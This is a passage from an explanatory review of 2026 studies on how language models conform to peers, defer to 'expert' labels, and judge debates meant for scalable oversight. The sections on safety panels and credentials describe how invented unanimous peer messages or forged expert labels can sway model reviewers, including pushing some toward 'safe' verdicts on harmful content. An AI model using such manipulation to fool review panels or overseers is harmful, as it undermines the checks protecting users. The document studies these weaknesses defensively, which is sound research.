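Step-by-step reasoning was the one partial exception. Across all of MMLU, its gains were small enough to be due to chance. But in the 20 subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the 37 subjects that depend on memory, neither changed much. Working through a problem correctly gives the model evidence that didn't come from its peers. On GPQA, where these models could rarely do this, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other methods.

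The researchers divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which makes the result less certain. However, an independent rater who saw only their rule classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The pattern would also help explain why GPT-4.1 could both learn from honest partners and resist compromised ones, since those experiments used mathematics and let the models write out their solutions.

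### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, answer yes. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven sets covering logic, facts and common sense. After its first answer, each model read short messages from six invented people, such as "I go with (B)". In one condition all six gave the right answer, and in another they all gave the same wrong answer. In the baseline, three gave the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

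What Qu and colleagues call harmful revision is corruption, and their beneficial revision is recovery. (The harmful-revision rate in the studies by Nilayam and colleagues is a different measure.) Each cell shows the rate with mixed peers and then with unanimous ones:

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed → all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
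| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Unanimously wrong peers raised the rate at which models switched from a right answer to a wrong one by 47.3 points, while unanimously right peers raised the rate of switching from wrong to right by only 18.8 points. When the peers were wrong, 56.8% of models that were already wrong switched to the peers' answer.

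The baseline exaggerates the contrast because peers in the mixed condition already favoured the right answer, which had three votes while no wrong answer had more than one. This left less room for unanimous right peers to help and more room for unanimous wrong peers to do harm. Qwen2.5-7B's beneficial revision, for example, started at 55.6%, so it could rise by at most 44.4 percentage points. Mistral-7B doesn't fit the pattern, because right peers changed its rate more than wrong peers did.

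Qu and colleagues point out two further reasons for the gap. The questions a model gets wrong are harder on average, and a bare answer letter may be enough to make a model doubt a right answer but not enough to show it why a wrong answer is wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite pattern. Four right peers corrected 59% of wrong answers on MMLU, 70% on GPQA and 95% on SimpleQA, while four wrong peers reversed 23%, 55% and 71% of right ones. They used larger models and different questions, so neither study settles whether it is generally easier for peers to correct a model or to mislead it.

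With real partners, correction usually outweighed harm. Nilayam and colleagues found that a stronger honest partner raised recovery by an average of 26.9 points, while a stronger adversarial partner raised corruption by 10.2 points. Their Qwen-7B rarely gave up a correct answer to an adversary that began with a wrong one, doing so in 2.6% of cases against Gemma-3-12B and 6.0% against GPT-OSS. By contrast, a Qwen model of the same size changed its answer 95.5% of the time when faced with six invented people.

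Several design differences could explain this. In the debates, Qwen faced one adversary instead of six, and an honest copy of itself might support the right answer. The partners sent full solutions instead of answer letters, so an honest partner could show where a mistake was, while an adversary had to defend a false step. The receiver also had room to check the math. The staged tests are closer to a product in which a model sees only other models' verdicts, while the debates are closer to one in which models exchange their work.

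Qu and colleagues also found that defences blocked good advice as well as bad. Asking models to think step by step cut the rate of harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers were unanimously wrong, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when peers were unanimously right. The models wrote their first reasoning before they saw any peers, and it stayed in the conversation, so a model that started with a wrong answer had already written an argument for it. Asking models to reflect after answering also reversed some beneficial changes, though it reversed harmful ones more often (48% against 30%).

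### The claim that everyone agrees

Products often add a summary after the individual answers, such as a line saying that all the models agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested how much that line contributes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions from MMLU that it answered correctly and confidently alone, together with arguments for a wrong answer written by three other models. Their main measure, yield, is the share of questions on which the model's internal activity was closer to the pattern for the wrong answer than to the one for the right answer:

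| What the prompt contained | Yield |
|---|---|
| Three arguments | 35.75% |
| Three arguments, then a claim that the wrong answer is correct | 69.75% |
| Three arguments, then a claim that all three agree on it | 81.00% |
| Only a claim that three models agree on it | 30.25% |
| Only a claim that it is correct | 64.00% |

The consensus line added 45 points to the effect of the arguments alone, and Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute the group's effect mainly to that line. But a closing line that simply said the answer was correct, without mentioning agreement, added 34 points, so only about 11 of the 45 points seem to come from the claim of agreement itself. Any closing line made it much clearer which answer the prompt favoured, because the arguments in this version didn't begin by naming an option and about one in six accidentally supported the right answer. Without any arguments, a claim that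 three models agreed had much less effect than a simple assertion.

The claim also worked better when it matched the number of arguments the model had been shown. After three arguments, the yield was 82.25% with "3 out of 3 sources" and 64.75% with "100 out of 100 sources."

A single correct peer greatly reduced yield. When one of the three models argued for the right answer, yield fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. When it stated the right answer without giving a reason, yield was still only 13.25%. This suggests that an honest partner can protect a weaker model just by disagreeing with the others, as long as it is right. The benefit was much smaller in Hussain and Nielbo's test, where replacing one of four wrong peers with a right one reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. A replacement that gave a different wrong answer brought no reliable benefit.

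Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce replies that people prefer. Du and colleagues suspected that this makes models too agreeable. To test that idea, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared four models with their base versions, which had not yet gone through instruction training or RLHF. The base versions gave way at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers presented the peers' arguments as the model's own earlier replies, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave way 92.0% of the time and the trained version 37.9%. Instruction training and RLHF therefore can't be the main cause, and they sometimes make a model less likely to give way.

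All these figures come from prompts that ended mid-sentence, which forced the model to name an option immediately. Without that ending, the effect of a unanimous group of four fell from 80.25% to 68.00%.

Results for the same model also vary widely between tests. When three named peers argued for a wrong answer in Kumarappan and Mujoo's study, Qwen2.5-7B had a yield of 8.3%, the lowest of the four trained models. In the study by Qu and colleagues, it was the easiest of four models to mislead, at 95.5%. The two studies used different questions, messages and measures, and Kumarappan and Mujoo kept only questions that the model answered confidently. A developer can't assume that a model that resisted its peers in one test will resist them in another.

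### When the answer is a safety verdict

Some products use a panel of models to decide whether a message is harmful. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested six open models as reviewers, five with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The reviewers judged 200 items from each of six sets, which included requests, replies and descriptions of everyday behaviour. The study measures whether models recognise harmful content, not whether they would produce it.

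Each reviewer judged an item alone, then again after reading one line from each of six invented peers. The peers had no comment in the control, and all six gave the wrong verdict in the main test. The panel flagged an item if at least four reviewers called it unsafe.

| | Alone | Silent peers | Wrong peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless items flagged, average reviewer | 36.4% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Harmless items flagged, panel | 21.6% | 43.0% | 100% |
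| Harmful items missed, average reviewer | not given | 8.2% | 22.1% |
| Harmful items missed, panel | not given | 6.3% | 7.7% |

When the peers were wrong, the panel flagged all 1,483 harmless cases. One was a question about the best way to gut a fish, which every reviewer had called safe when judging alone. Voting normally removes mistakes that only a few reviewers make, but here most reviewers made the same mistake and outvoted the few that were right. If five reviewers always raise a false alarm and the sixth does a quarter of the time, their average false-alarm rate is 87.5%, but the panel's is 100%.

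The reviewers were much easier to push towards caution. When peers contradicted the verdict a reviewer had given without hearing from them, the reviewer switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time and to "safe" only 16.8% of the time. This is why the panel missed few additional harmful items. An attacker could use peer messages to get harmless material blocked, but would have more trouble getting harmful material approved.

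That protection depends on which models are on the panel. Qwen2.5-7B switched to "safe" 95.6% of the time, so an attacker could easily manipulate a system that relied on it alone. Qwen2.5-32B switched to "safe" only 17.2% of the time and to "unsafe" 10.5% of the time. This fits the idea that stronger models switch less often, but it compares only one pair of models.

Hu and Qu ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models, with at most 40 harmless items from each of three sets. GPT-3.5-turbo changed every "safe" verdict to "unsafe". Depending on the set, GPT-4o-mini changed between 78% and 95% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini changed between 8% and 20%. The newer GPT-5.4-mini changed between 12% and 58%, so newer models were not always steadier.

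Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to think independently restored only 44% of the verdicts it had changed. Collecting votes before the reviewers see any shared message would avoid the problem more reliably. When the reviewers judged alone, the panel flagged 21.6% of harmless items, about half its rate with silent peers.

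## Do models defer to a partner because it is called an expert?

The invented peers in those conformity tests mostly had no titles, but real products often describe one model to another. A model that reads an expert's message may change its answer because the reasoning persuades it or because it defers to the author's supposed status. To separate persuasion from deference, an experimenter has to send the same message, in the same place, under different labels. If the answer changes with the label, the model is deferring to status. Experiments on this mostly measure answers and opinions, and hardly any measure harmful behaviour.

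Some often-cited evidence doesn't test the effect of an expert label. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers for the claim that capable peers or apparent experts can override a model's correct reasoning. In one of them, Ko and colleagues report an effect of "perceived expertise", but they ran the adversaries on larger models and didn't give them any title. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when its three adversaries ran on Qwen2.5-14B instead of on copies of itself. The larger model persuaded it with better arguments, or perhaps with familiar ones, since Qwen2.5-14B misled Qwen models more than GPT-4o did in several tasks.

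*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of labels. After a model answered a question, a user suggested a wrong alternative. The user either offered it without comment, claimed to believe it, or attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Models generally switched more often as the claimed authority rose. On economics questions, the expert label made a Mistral and a Qwen model switch more often even when they had given the same answer every time the researchers asked. The label affected GPT-5.4 mainly on questions where its answers varied. But the models answered without written reasoning, and the study counted switches whether or not the first answer was right, so it doesn't show that an expert label makes models abandon correct reasoning.

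### The same answer under different labels

The most extreme result comes from a simulated clinic. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, passed cases along a chain of five agents, each of which acted once:

1. Agent 1 adds risk scores to the patient's record.
2. Agent 2 applies clinical guidelines and recommends Plan A, the correct treatment.
3. Agent 3, which plays a senior clinician with strong biases, recommends the wrong Plan B.
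4. Agent 4 checks for allergies, contraindications and dosing errors.
5. Agent 5 writes the final plan.

The last two agents chose Plan A in all ten runs where they received no description of agent 3's standing. They chose Plan B in all ten runs where their instructions described agent 3 as highly experienced, even though the same instructions warned that authorities may be wrong.

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0 in 10 and 10 in 10, but the set-up made deference easy. Agent 4 could make only procedural checks, so it couldn't object to Plan B on medical grounds. The description also appeared in the agents' instructions, where a model could reasonably take it as a hint from the developer about whom to follow. An attacker who can write messages but not instructions might have less success with the same words.

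Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared labels on a larger scale. They gave four models yes-or-no questions with a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." In other versions the nine were friends or other language models. None gave reasons. When all nine were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer this often:

| Test | Nine other models | Nine experts |
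|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a short passage) | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA (questions that take several steps) | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS (moral judgments) | 38.7% | 63.9% |

The models would have made some of these mistakes anyway. On BoolQ they got about 11% of questions wrong without hearing from anyone. Hearing from nine other models added about 5 percentage points to that error rate, and hearing from nine experts added about 25. Friends had almost the same influence as other models, so being human did not by itself make a source more influential.

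When one human and one model contradicted each other, the receivers usually kept their own answer. When the human was called an expert, the receivers changed only about 7% of their answers on the two factual tests, but more than 90% of those changes were towards the expert's answer. When the human was called a friend, about 60% of the changes were towards the other model's answer.

The rank of the expert matters too. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions saying that a certain person thinks a certain answer is right, and varied the person's seniority. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which got 54.3% of medical questions right without any such line, changed as follows:

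| Who endorses the answer | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 points | −9.3 points |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 points | −35.6 points |

The physician's label increased the weight of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. That isn't necessarily a bad policy. If the physician is right with probability *p*, the average change in accuracy is

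38.1 × *p* − 35.6 × (1 − *p*)

which is positive whenever *p* is above about 48%. A real physician would presumably clear that bar on most exam questions. Following the label helps as long as it is true and the person behind it is honest.

Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. Their method can't really show that, because they read each model's answer from its probabilities for the options, without letting it reason first.

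Models can also distinguish between kinds of authority. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models the same wrong answers to trivia questions, attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. The verified source reversed between 45% and 88% of right answers in seven of eight models, and in most models it had more effect than the user. Neither swayed Gemini-3.1-Pro.

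In three open models, the researchers then removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement, and agreement with wrong sources fell by 65 to 80 points. Removing the pattern for a user's endorsement had a much smaller effect on that agreement. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore leave it just as deferential to sources. This matters for mixed pairs because a partner's advice often arrives as tool output, as it does in Anthropic's product, and the receiver may treat it more like a source than like a user's opinion. Kumar and Chopra didn't test advice from partner models.

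### Shared identity and credentials

A peer's label can change a model's answer even when the label has nothing to do with expertise. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested twelve open models on questions they had answered correctly alone. Each model was shown an answer from seven scripted peers, given only as a letter. The researchers told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each peer as a member of the same group or another one. The groups were "Blue" and "Green", AI and human, or two model families. In a separate test, the labels were safety credentials, such as "safety-audited agent" and "unaudited agent".

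These are the shares of right answers that the models gave up for the majority's wrong one. In the rows with a correct peer, it replaces one of the seven wrong peers, and in the credential rows the model itself also has the credential:

| The peers | Right answers given up |
|---|---|
| No labels, all wrong | 13.3% |
| Same group as the model, all wrong | 16.7% |
| Same group, with one correct peer from the other group | 21.4% |
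| Other group, all wrong | 7.6% |
| Other group, with one correct peer from the model's group | 5.2% |
| Credentialed, all wrong | 23.5% |
| Credentialed, with one correct credentialed peer | 20.6% |
| Credentialed, with one correct peer lacking the credential | 35.8% |

Of the three groupings, the arbitrary colours had the largest effect on resistance to outsiders. A unanimous Green majority persuaded Blue models only 4.2% of the time. The safety credentials were just as irrelevant to the task, since a safety audit does not show that an agent can solve a logic puzzle.

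In the last row, models followed the wrong majority 12 points more often when a correct peer without the credential replaced a wrong peer. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that an honest partner will protect a weaker model. One possible reason is that models may ignore a label that every peer has, but choose between trusted and untrusted sources when a single dissenter lacks it. Whatever the cause, if a developer marks some agents as approved, adding a correct agent without that mark could make the other models less accurate.

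Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the unlabelled rate from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership. The researchers tested credentials only when the models answered without reasoning, so it's unclear whether reasoning would also weaken the effects of credentials.

### Tracing a change of mind

When a model sees only its partner's answer, it has little besides the partner's label to judge that answer by. In a debate, it can also read the partner's argument. Batra and colleagues tested which part of a message changes a model's answer, using three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. As a control, each model also reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds.

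The first experiment tested when models change their answers. Each model was stopped just after it had read its peers' messages, before it wrote any reasoning, and forced to answer. Among cases in which Qwen3.5-9B later changed its answer in debate, 65.4% of the forced answers already matched the new one, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. A model's written explanation is therefore often a poor record of why it changed its answer.

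For Qwen, a peer's reasoning without its final answer line had about twice the effect of the answer line alone. The reasoning may have persuaded Qwen, but reasoning usually makes its answer obvious, so Qwen may still have been following the answer. A model can also be swayed by an argument without checking it.

The authorship label also mattered. When Batra and colleagues presented a peer's response, word for word, as the receiver's own earlier one, the odds that the receiver would favour the answer in that response rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model.

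Finally, they described the peer either as a tenured professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". The paper reports changes in log-odds. Converted to odds, they show how much each description multiplied the receiver's preference for the peer's answer over its own:

| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
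|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Strong record instead of poor record | 1.75 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

All three models gave more weight to the track record than to the title, and a poor record reduced deference by more than the title of professor increased it. A track record is a more sensible basis for deference, and it is the closest of these labels to "a stronger model". But the models couldn't verify the record, which was just another phrase in the prompt.

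### Why do groups under-use a named expert?

This deference seems inconsistent with the behaviour of the teams that Pappu and colleagues studied, which often failed to use an expert even after learning who it was. The apparent conflict comes partly from how researchers describe the same behaviour. A model that gives an expert partial weight looks too deferential when the expert is wrong and too stubborn when the expert is right. In Bajaj and Tiganj's test, the model resisted nine wrong experts in almost two thirds of the BoolQ cases. If the experts had been right, the same resistance would have looked like a failure to use expertise.

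That doesn't explain why the clinical chain deferred every time. One difference is that its agents each acted once and in order, while Pappu's teams could discuss. But deference can persist through discussion. In *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model discussed for 12 turns which of two texts was better, a question with no right answer. One copy had the role "General Public" and the other a title such as "Expert" or "Judge". With DeepSeek R1, on one set of texts, the General Public copy agreed with the Expert's first verdict 82.5% of the time at the start and 92.5% by the fourth turn. On the other set, agreement rose from 91.7% to 100%.

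Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the titled copy holding its position while the other was flexible. When a titled GPT-4o called the two texts equal, the untitled copy didn't follow it. The titled copy's firmness may explain more of the puzzle than the discussion itself does. Agent 3 in the clinic acted only once, so it couldn't back down. Pappu's experts could, and an expert label may have little effect if the expert then agrees to a compromise. In Choi's free conversations, though, the title could also have changed how the titled copy argued, so the growing agreement may not be purely deference to status.

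The number of listeners probably matters too. The clinic's final plan depended on one agent, while an expert in a team of four had to persuade enough teammates to win a vote, and those teammates were also reading each other. The larger shortfall in Pappu's teams of eight fits this explanation, although those teams also had more rival opinions to balance.

The evidence is better that deference, like conformity in general, falls when a model can check the answer, because reasoning removed most of the identity effects in the same models on the same questions. Some of the highest rates of deference were on Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions, which a model can't work out. In Bajaj and Tiganj's tests, models followed wrong experts far more on moral questions than on questions about a passage they could read, but the expert label added a similar amount over the "other models" label in each test,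 between 20 and 25 points. Those models had to answer yes or no immediately, so they may not have made much use of the passage.

A model that can check an answer may not do so if its role discourages it. The clinic's last two agents chose the correct plan whenever nobody praised agent 3, so they evidently had enough information to identify it, but praise for agent 3 made them ignore that information.

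### What a label reveals about a partner

A true label of superior ability tells the receiver that its partner is often right when it is honest. It gives no information about whether the partner is honest. In terms of odds,

odds of compromise after the label = odds before × P(label if compromised) / P(label if honest)

If a developer describes the partner the same way whether or not it is compromised, the description is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change the odds that the partner is compromised. A partner with a 10% chance of being compromised still has a 10% chance after the receiver is told that it is an expert.

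If anyone can write the "expert" label, it may even be evidence that the partner is compromised. Suppose 10% of partners are compromised, and that compromised partners always label themselves experts while honest ones do so half the time. A partner with the label then has about an 18% chance of being compromised.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends authenticating agents outside the conversation, since a model can't verify a credential from the text it reads. Authentication would stop an attacker from copying the label, but a genuine expert would still pass the check if an attacker had altered its instructions or documents. It would also have made no difference in the clinic, where the description was in the right place and agent 3 was the agent it described.

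A developer could instead leave the label out and let the receiver judge the partner's work. The receiver may then reject a right answer from an honest partner whose reasoning it can't follow, because the label may have been its only good reason to accept the answer. But when the receiver is almost as good as its partner, a label that produces complete deference helps only if the partner is very unlikely to be compromised. For GPT-4.1 with GPT-OSS-120B, the chance of compromise would have to be below about 5%.

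## Does hearing two strong models argue protect a weaker judge?

A weaker model with one strong adviser has little protection if that adviser is wrong or compromised, and a label doesn't add any. One possible remedy is to have a second strong model attack what the first one writes and let the weaker model decide between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Unlike a peer, the judge only listens and picks a winner. The tests below measure whether answers are correct, not harmful behaviour.

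### The case for debate

People can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. Checking fails when the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the judge to see, so Irving and colleagues propose having a second model point out the flaw. If that criticism is misleading, the first model can show why, and the two models keep arguing until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to decide.

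"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one chain of objections instead of every argument about both places. If each debater always chooses its best reply, that chain is good evidence of how the others would have ended.

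The judge may only have to check one small claim. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and Alice says there are 26 primes, when there are 25. Alice then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and answers 15 and 11. The true figures are 15 and 10, so Bob disputes the second half, and Alice has to split that one too. After at most seven splits, they are arguing about whether a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge sees that 91 is 7 × 13, so Alice loses.

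The contrast with a single adviser can be written in symbols. Let H be 1 if the judge accepts an answer to question *q* after reading Alice's statement *x* and, in a debate, Bob's reply *y*:

single adviser: ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) = 1

debate: ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The first line means that some statement convinces the judge, and a false statement can do that if it sounds right. The second means that some statement convinces the judge no matter what Bob replies. If both debaters played perfectly and had enough turns, a judge that can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Irving and colleagues offer this result as an analogy, since they don't expect real models to reach that limit.

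Their central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, and training the models against each other should teach them to do so. The assumption can fail if Alice is much stronger than Bob, because Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using two copies of one model avoids that problem, but the copies may share blind spots. Bob may also be unable to change the mind of a judge who already believes Alice's false claim.

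Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment in which the judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, whereas a language model can invent evidence. The liar also had to name a digit at the start and keep to it. Without that rule, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

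### One adviser as the control

Researchers call the single-adviser arrangement consultancy. One model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the method to Michael and colleagues (2023) and notes that ordinary use of a single model has the same structure.

In most experiments, though, researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose there are two possible answers, the adviser is right on a share *s* of the questions, and the judge follows it a share *f* of the time whether or not it is right. The judge's accuracy is then

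*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*)

If the judge follows the adviser 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy is 50% when *s*, the share of questions the adviser gets right, is 50%, and 74% when *s* is 90%. An experiment in which the adviser is wrong half the time is a fair test of an adviser that is often compromised, but it makes an ordinary, mostly honest adviser look much worse than it is.

The best early result for debate came from Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for people. When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate if they heard two opposing models and less accurate if they heard only one, as Irving's argument predicts.

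Part of that benefit came from the judge learning what the hidden text contained. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) included tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and whether it beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the task. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only modestly. When the advisers could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy.

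### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent comparison of people and models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of claims on ten scientific and technological topics, each pairing a true claim with a false one. In one pair, the true claim is that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then decided they weren't viable.

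Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the single adviser. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words for its assigned claim. It also had to keep to a broader position, so the debater defending the false claim about flights had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges answered before and after reading the arguments.

The study involved 507 people, divided among five conditions. The main results come from 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a single adviser. The counts in the last two columns follow from the paper's percentages:

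| What people heard | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Single adviser | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The single adviser and the debate corrected about the same share of people's wrong answers, but the adviser also talked people out of 44% of their right answers, compared with 11% in the debate. Hearing an opponent therefore seems to have protected people mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. Yet people's confidence rose more with the single adviser (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than with the debate (from 58 to 68).

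The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Two other groups also read a debate and answered before any discussion. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so the benefit looks real but closer to 10 points than to 16.

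Carro and colleagues also tested whether people would apply what they had learned to a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy was 58.4% after the debate, compared with 50.6% on a different claim before it, but chance could explain the difference.

### Models as judges

The same debates gave mixed results with model judges:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
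| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and even that result is borderline. Its 198 answers came from about 100 pairs of claims, each used twice with the debaters in a different order, so the answers aren't fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy with a single adviser (from 84.38% to 76.56%) as with a debate.

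The three small models lost the most, which is discouraging for anyone who wants debate to protect a weak judge. Much of the loss came from a preference for whichever argument they read first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true claim's defender came first, which was better than it had done alone, but only 42.4% when the defender came second, which was much worse. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A developer could show such a judge both orders and accept only a verdict that stays the same, though Carro and colleagues didn't test this.

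### Are people better judges than models?

The paper's title suggests that people have an ability that weaker models lack. The results don't establish that, because the two kinds of judge started with such different accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 17 of its 162 right answers, and people in the main debate group lost 4 of their 38, a rate of 10.5% in both cases. The model had far more right answers to lose. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their minds at the same rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points.

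Claude did correct a smaller share of its errors than people did, 5 of 28 compared with 19 of 54. But even at that rate, it would have gained about 6 points if it had started at 41%, as people did. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 errors and lost 2 of its 168 right answers, both better rates than people's. Projections like the 6-point gain are uncertain, because a judge that starts with more knowledge may change its mind at different rates, but they suggest that much of the contrast comes from what the judges already knew.

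Carro and colleagues tried to remove this difference by prompting each judge to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. This lowered starting accuracy to between 50% and 54% for all but the three small models. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 9.9 points and GPT-4o's by 7.1, both significantly. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

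An assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The prompt told judges to respond "authentically" from their assigned view, to rely only on that view and the arguments, and to set aside their general knowledge. It also allowed them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions could seem to conflict. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when its assigned belief was false, and rose from 86.4% to 99.5% when it was true. The model may have been following its instructions more closely rather than failing to recognise the truth.

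The questions and the debate format limit the comparison further. The 100 pairs cover only ten topics, so many pairs share an underlying fact, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers wrote the claims, and no outside expert checked them. One debater always had to defend a falsehood, while in Irving's design both debaters may choose the true answer.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer might use several. Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers in threes after the fact, and the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. The arithmetic of voting explains much of this, since three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time will have a correct majority about 63% of the time. People didn't become more accurate by talking to each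 other after the debate (63.0% before talking, 62.2% after).

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven model judges, again with assigned beliefs. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models, each with a different demographic profile. The judges read the debate and then discussed it among themselves. As in other tests of conformity, judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answer.

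In panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority gave way more often than judges in a mistaken one. Mixed panels reversed this:

| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the result for identical models could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the three-judge panels, the difference between correct and mistaken minorities wasn't significant. The judges were also exchanging opinions under instructions to hold certain beliefs, and they weren't rewarded for exposing errors. There is better evidence that mixing judges matters, at least in panels of seven, where it significantly changed which minority gave way. Discussion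 raised the accuracy of those mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. It's unclear whether the different models or the different profiles were responsible.

Requiring identical panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could explain much of that fall.

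### When a critic helps

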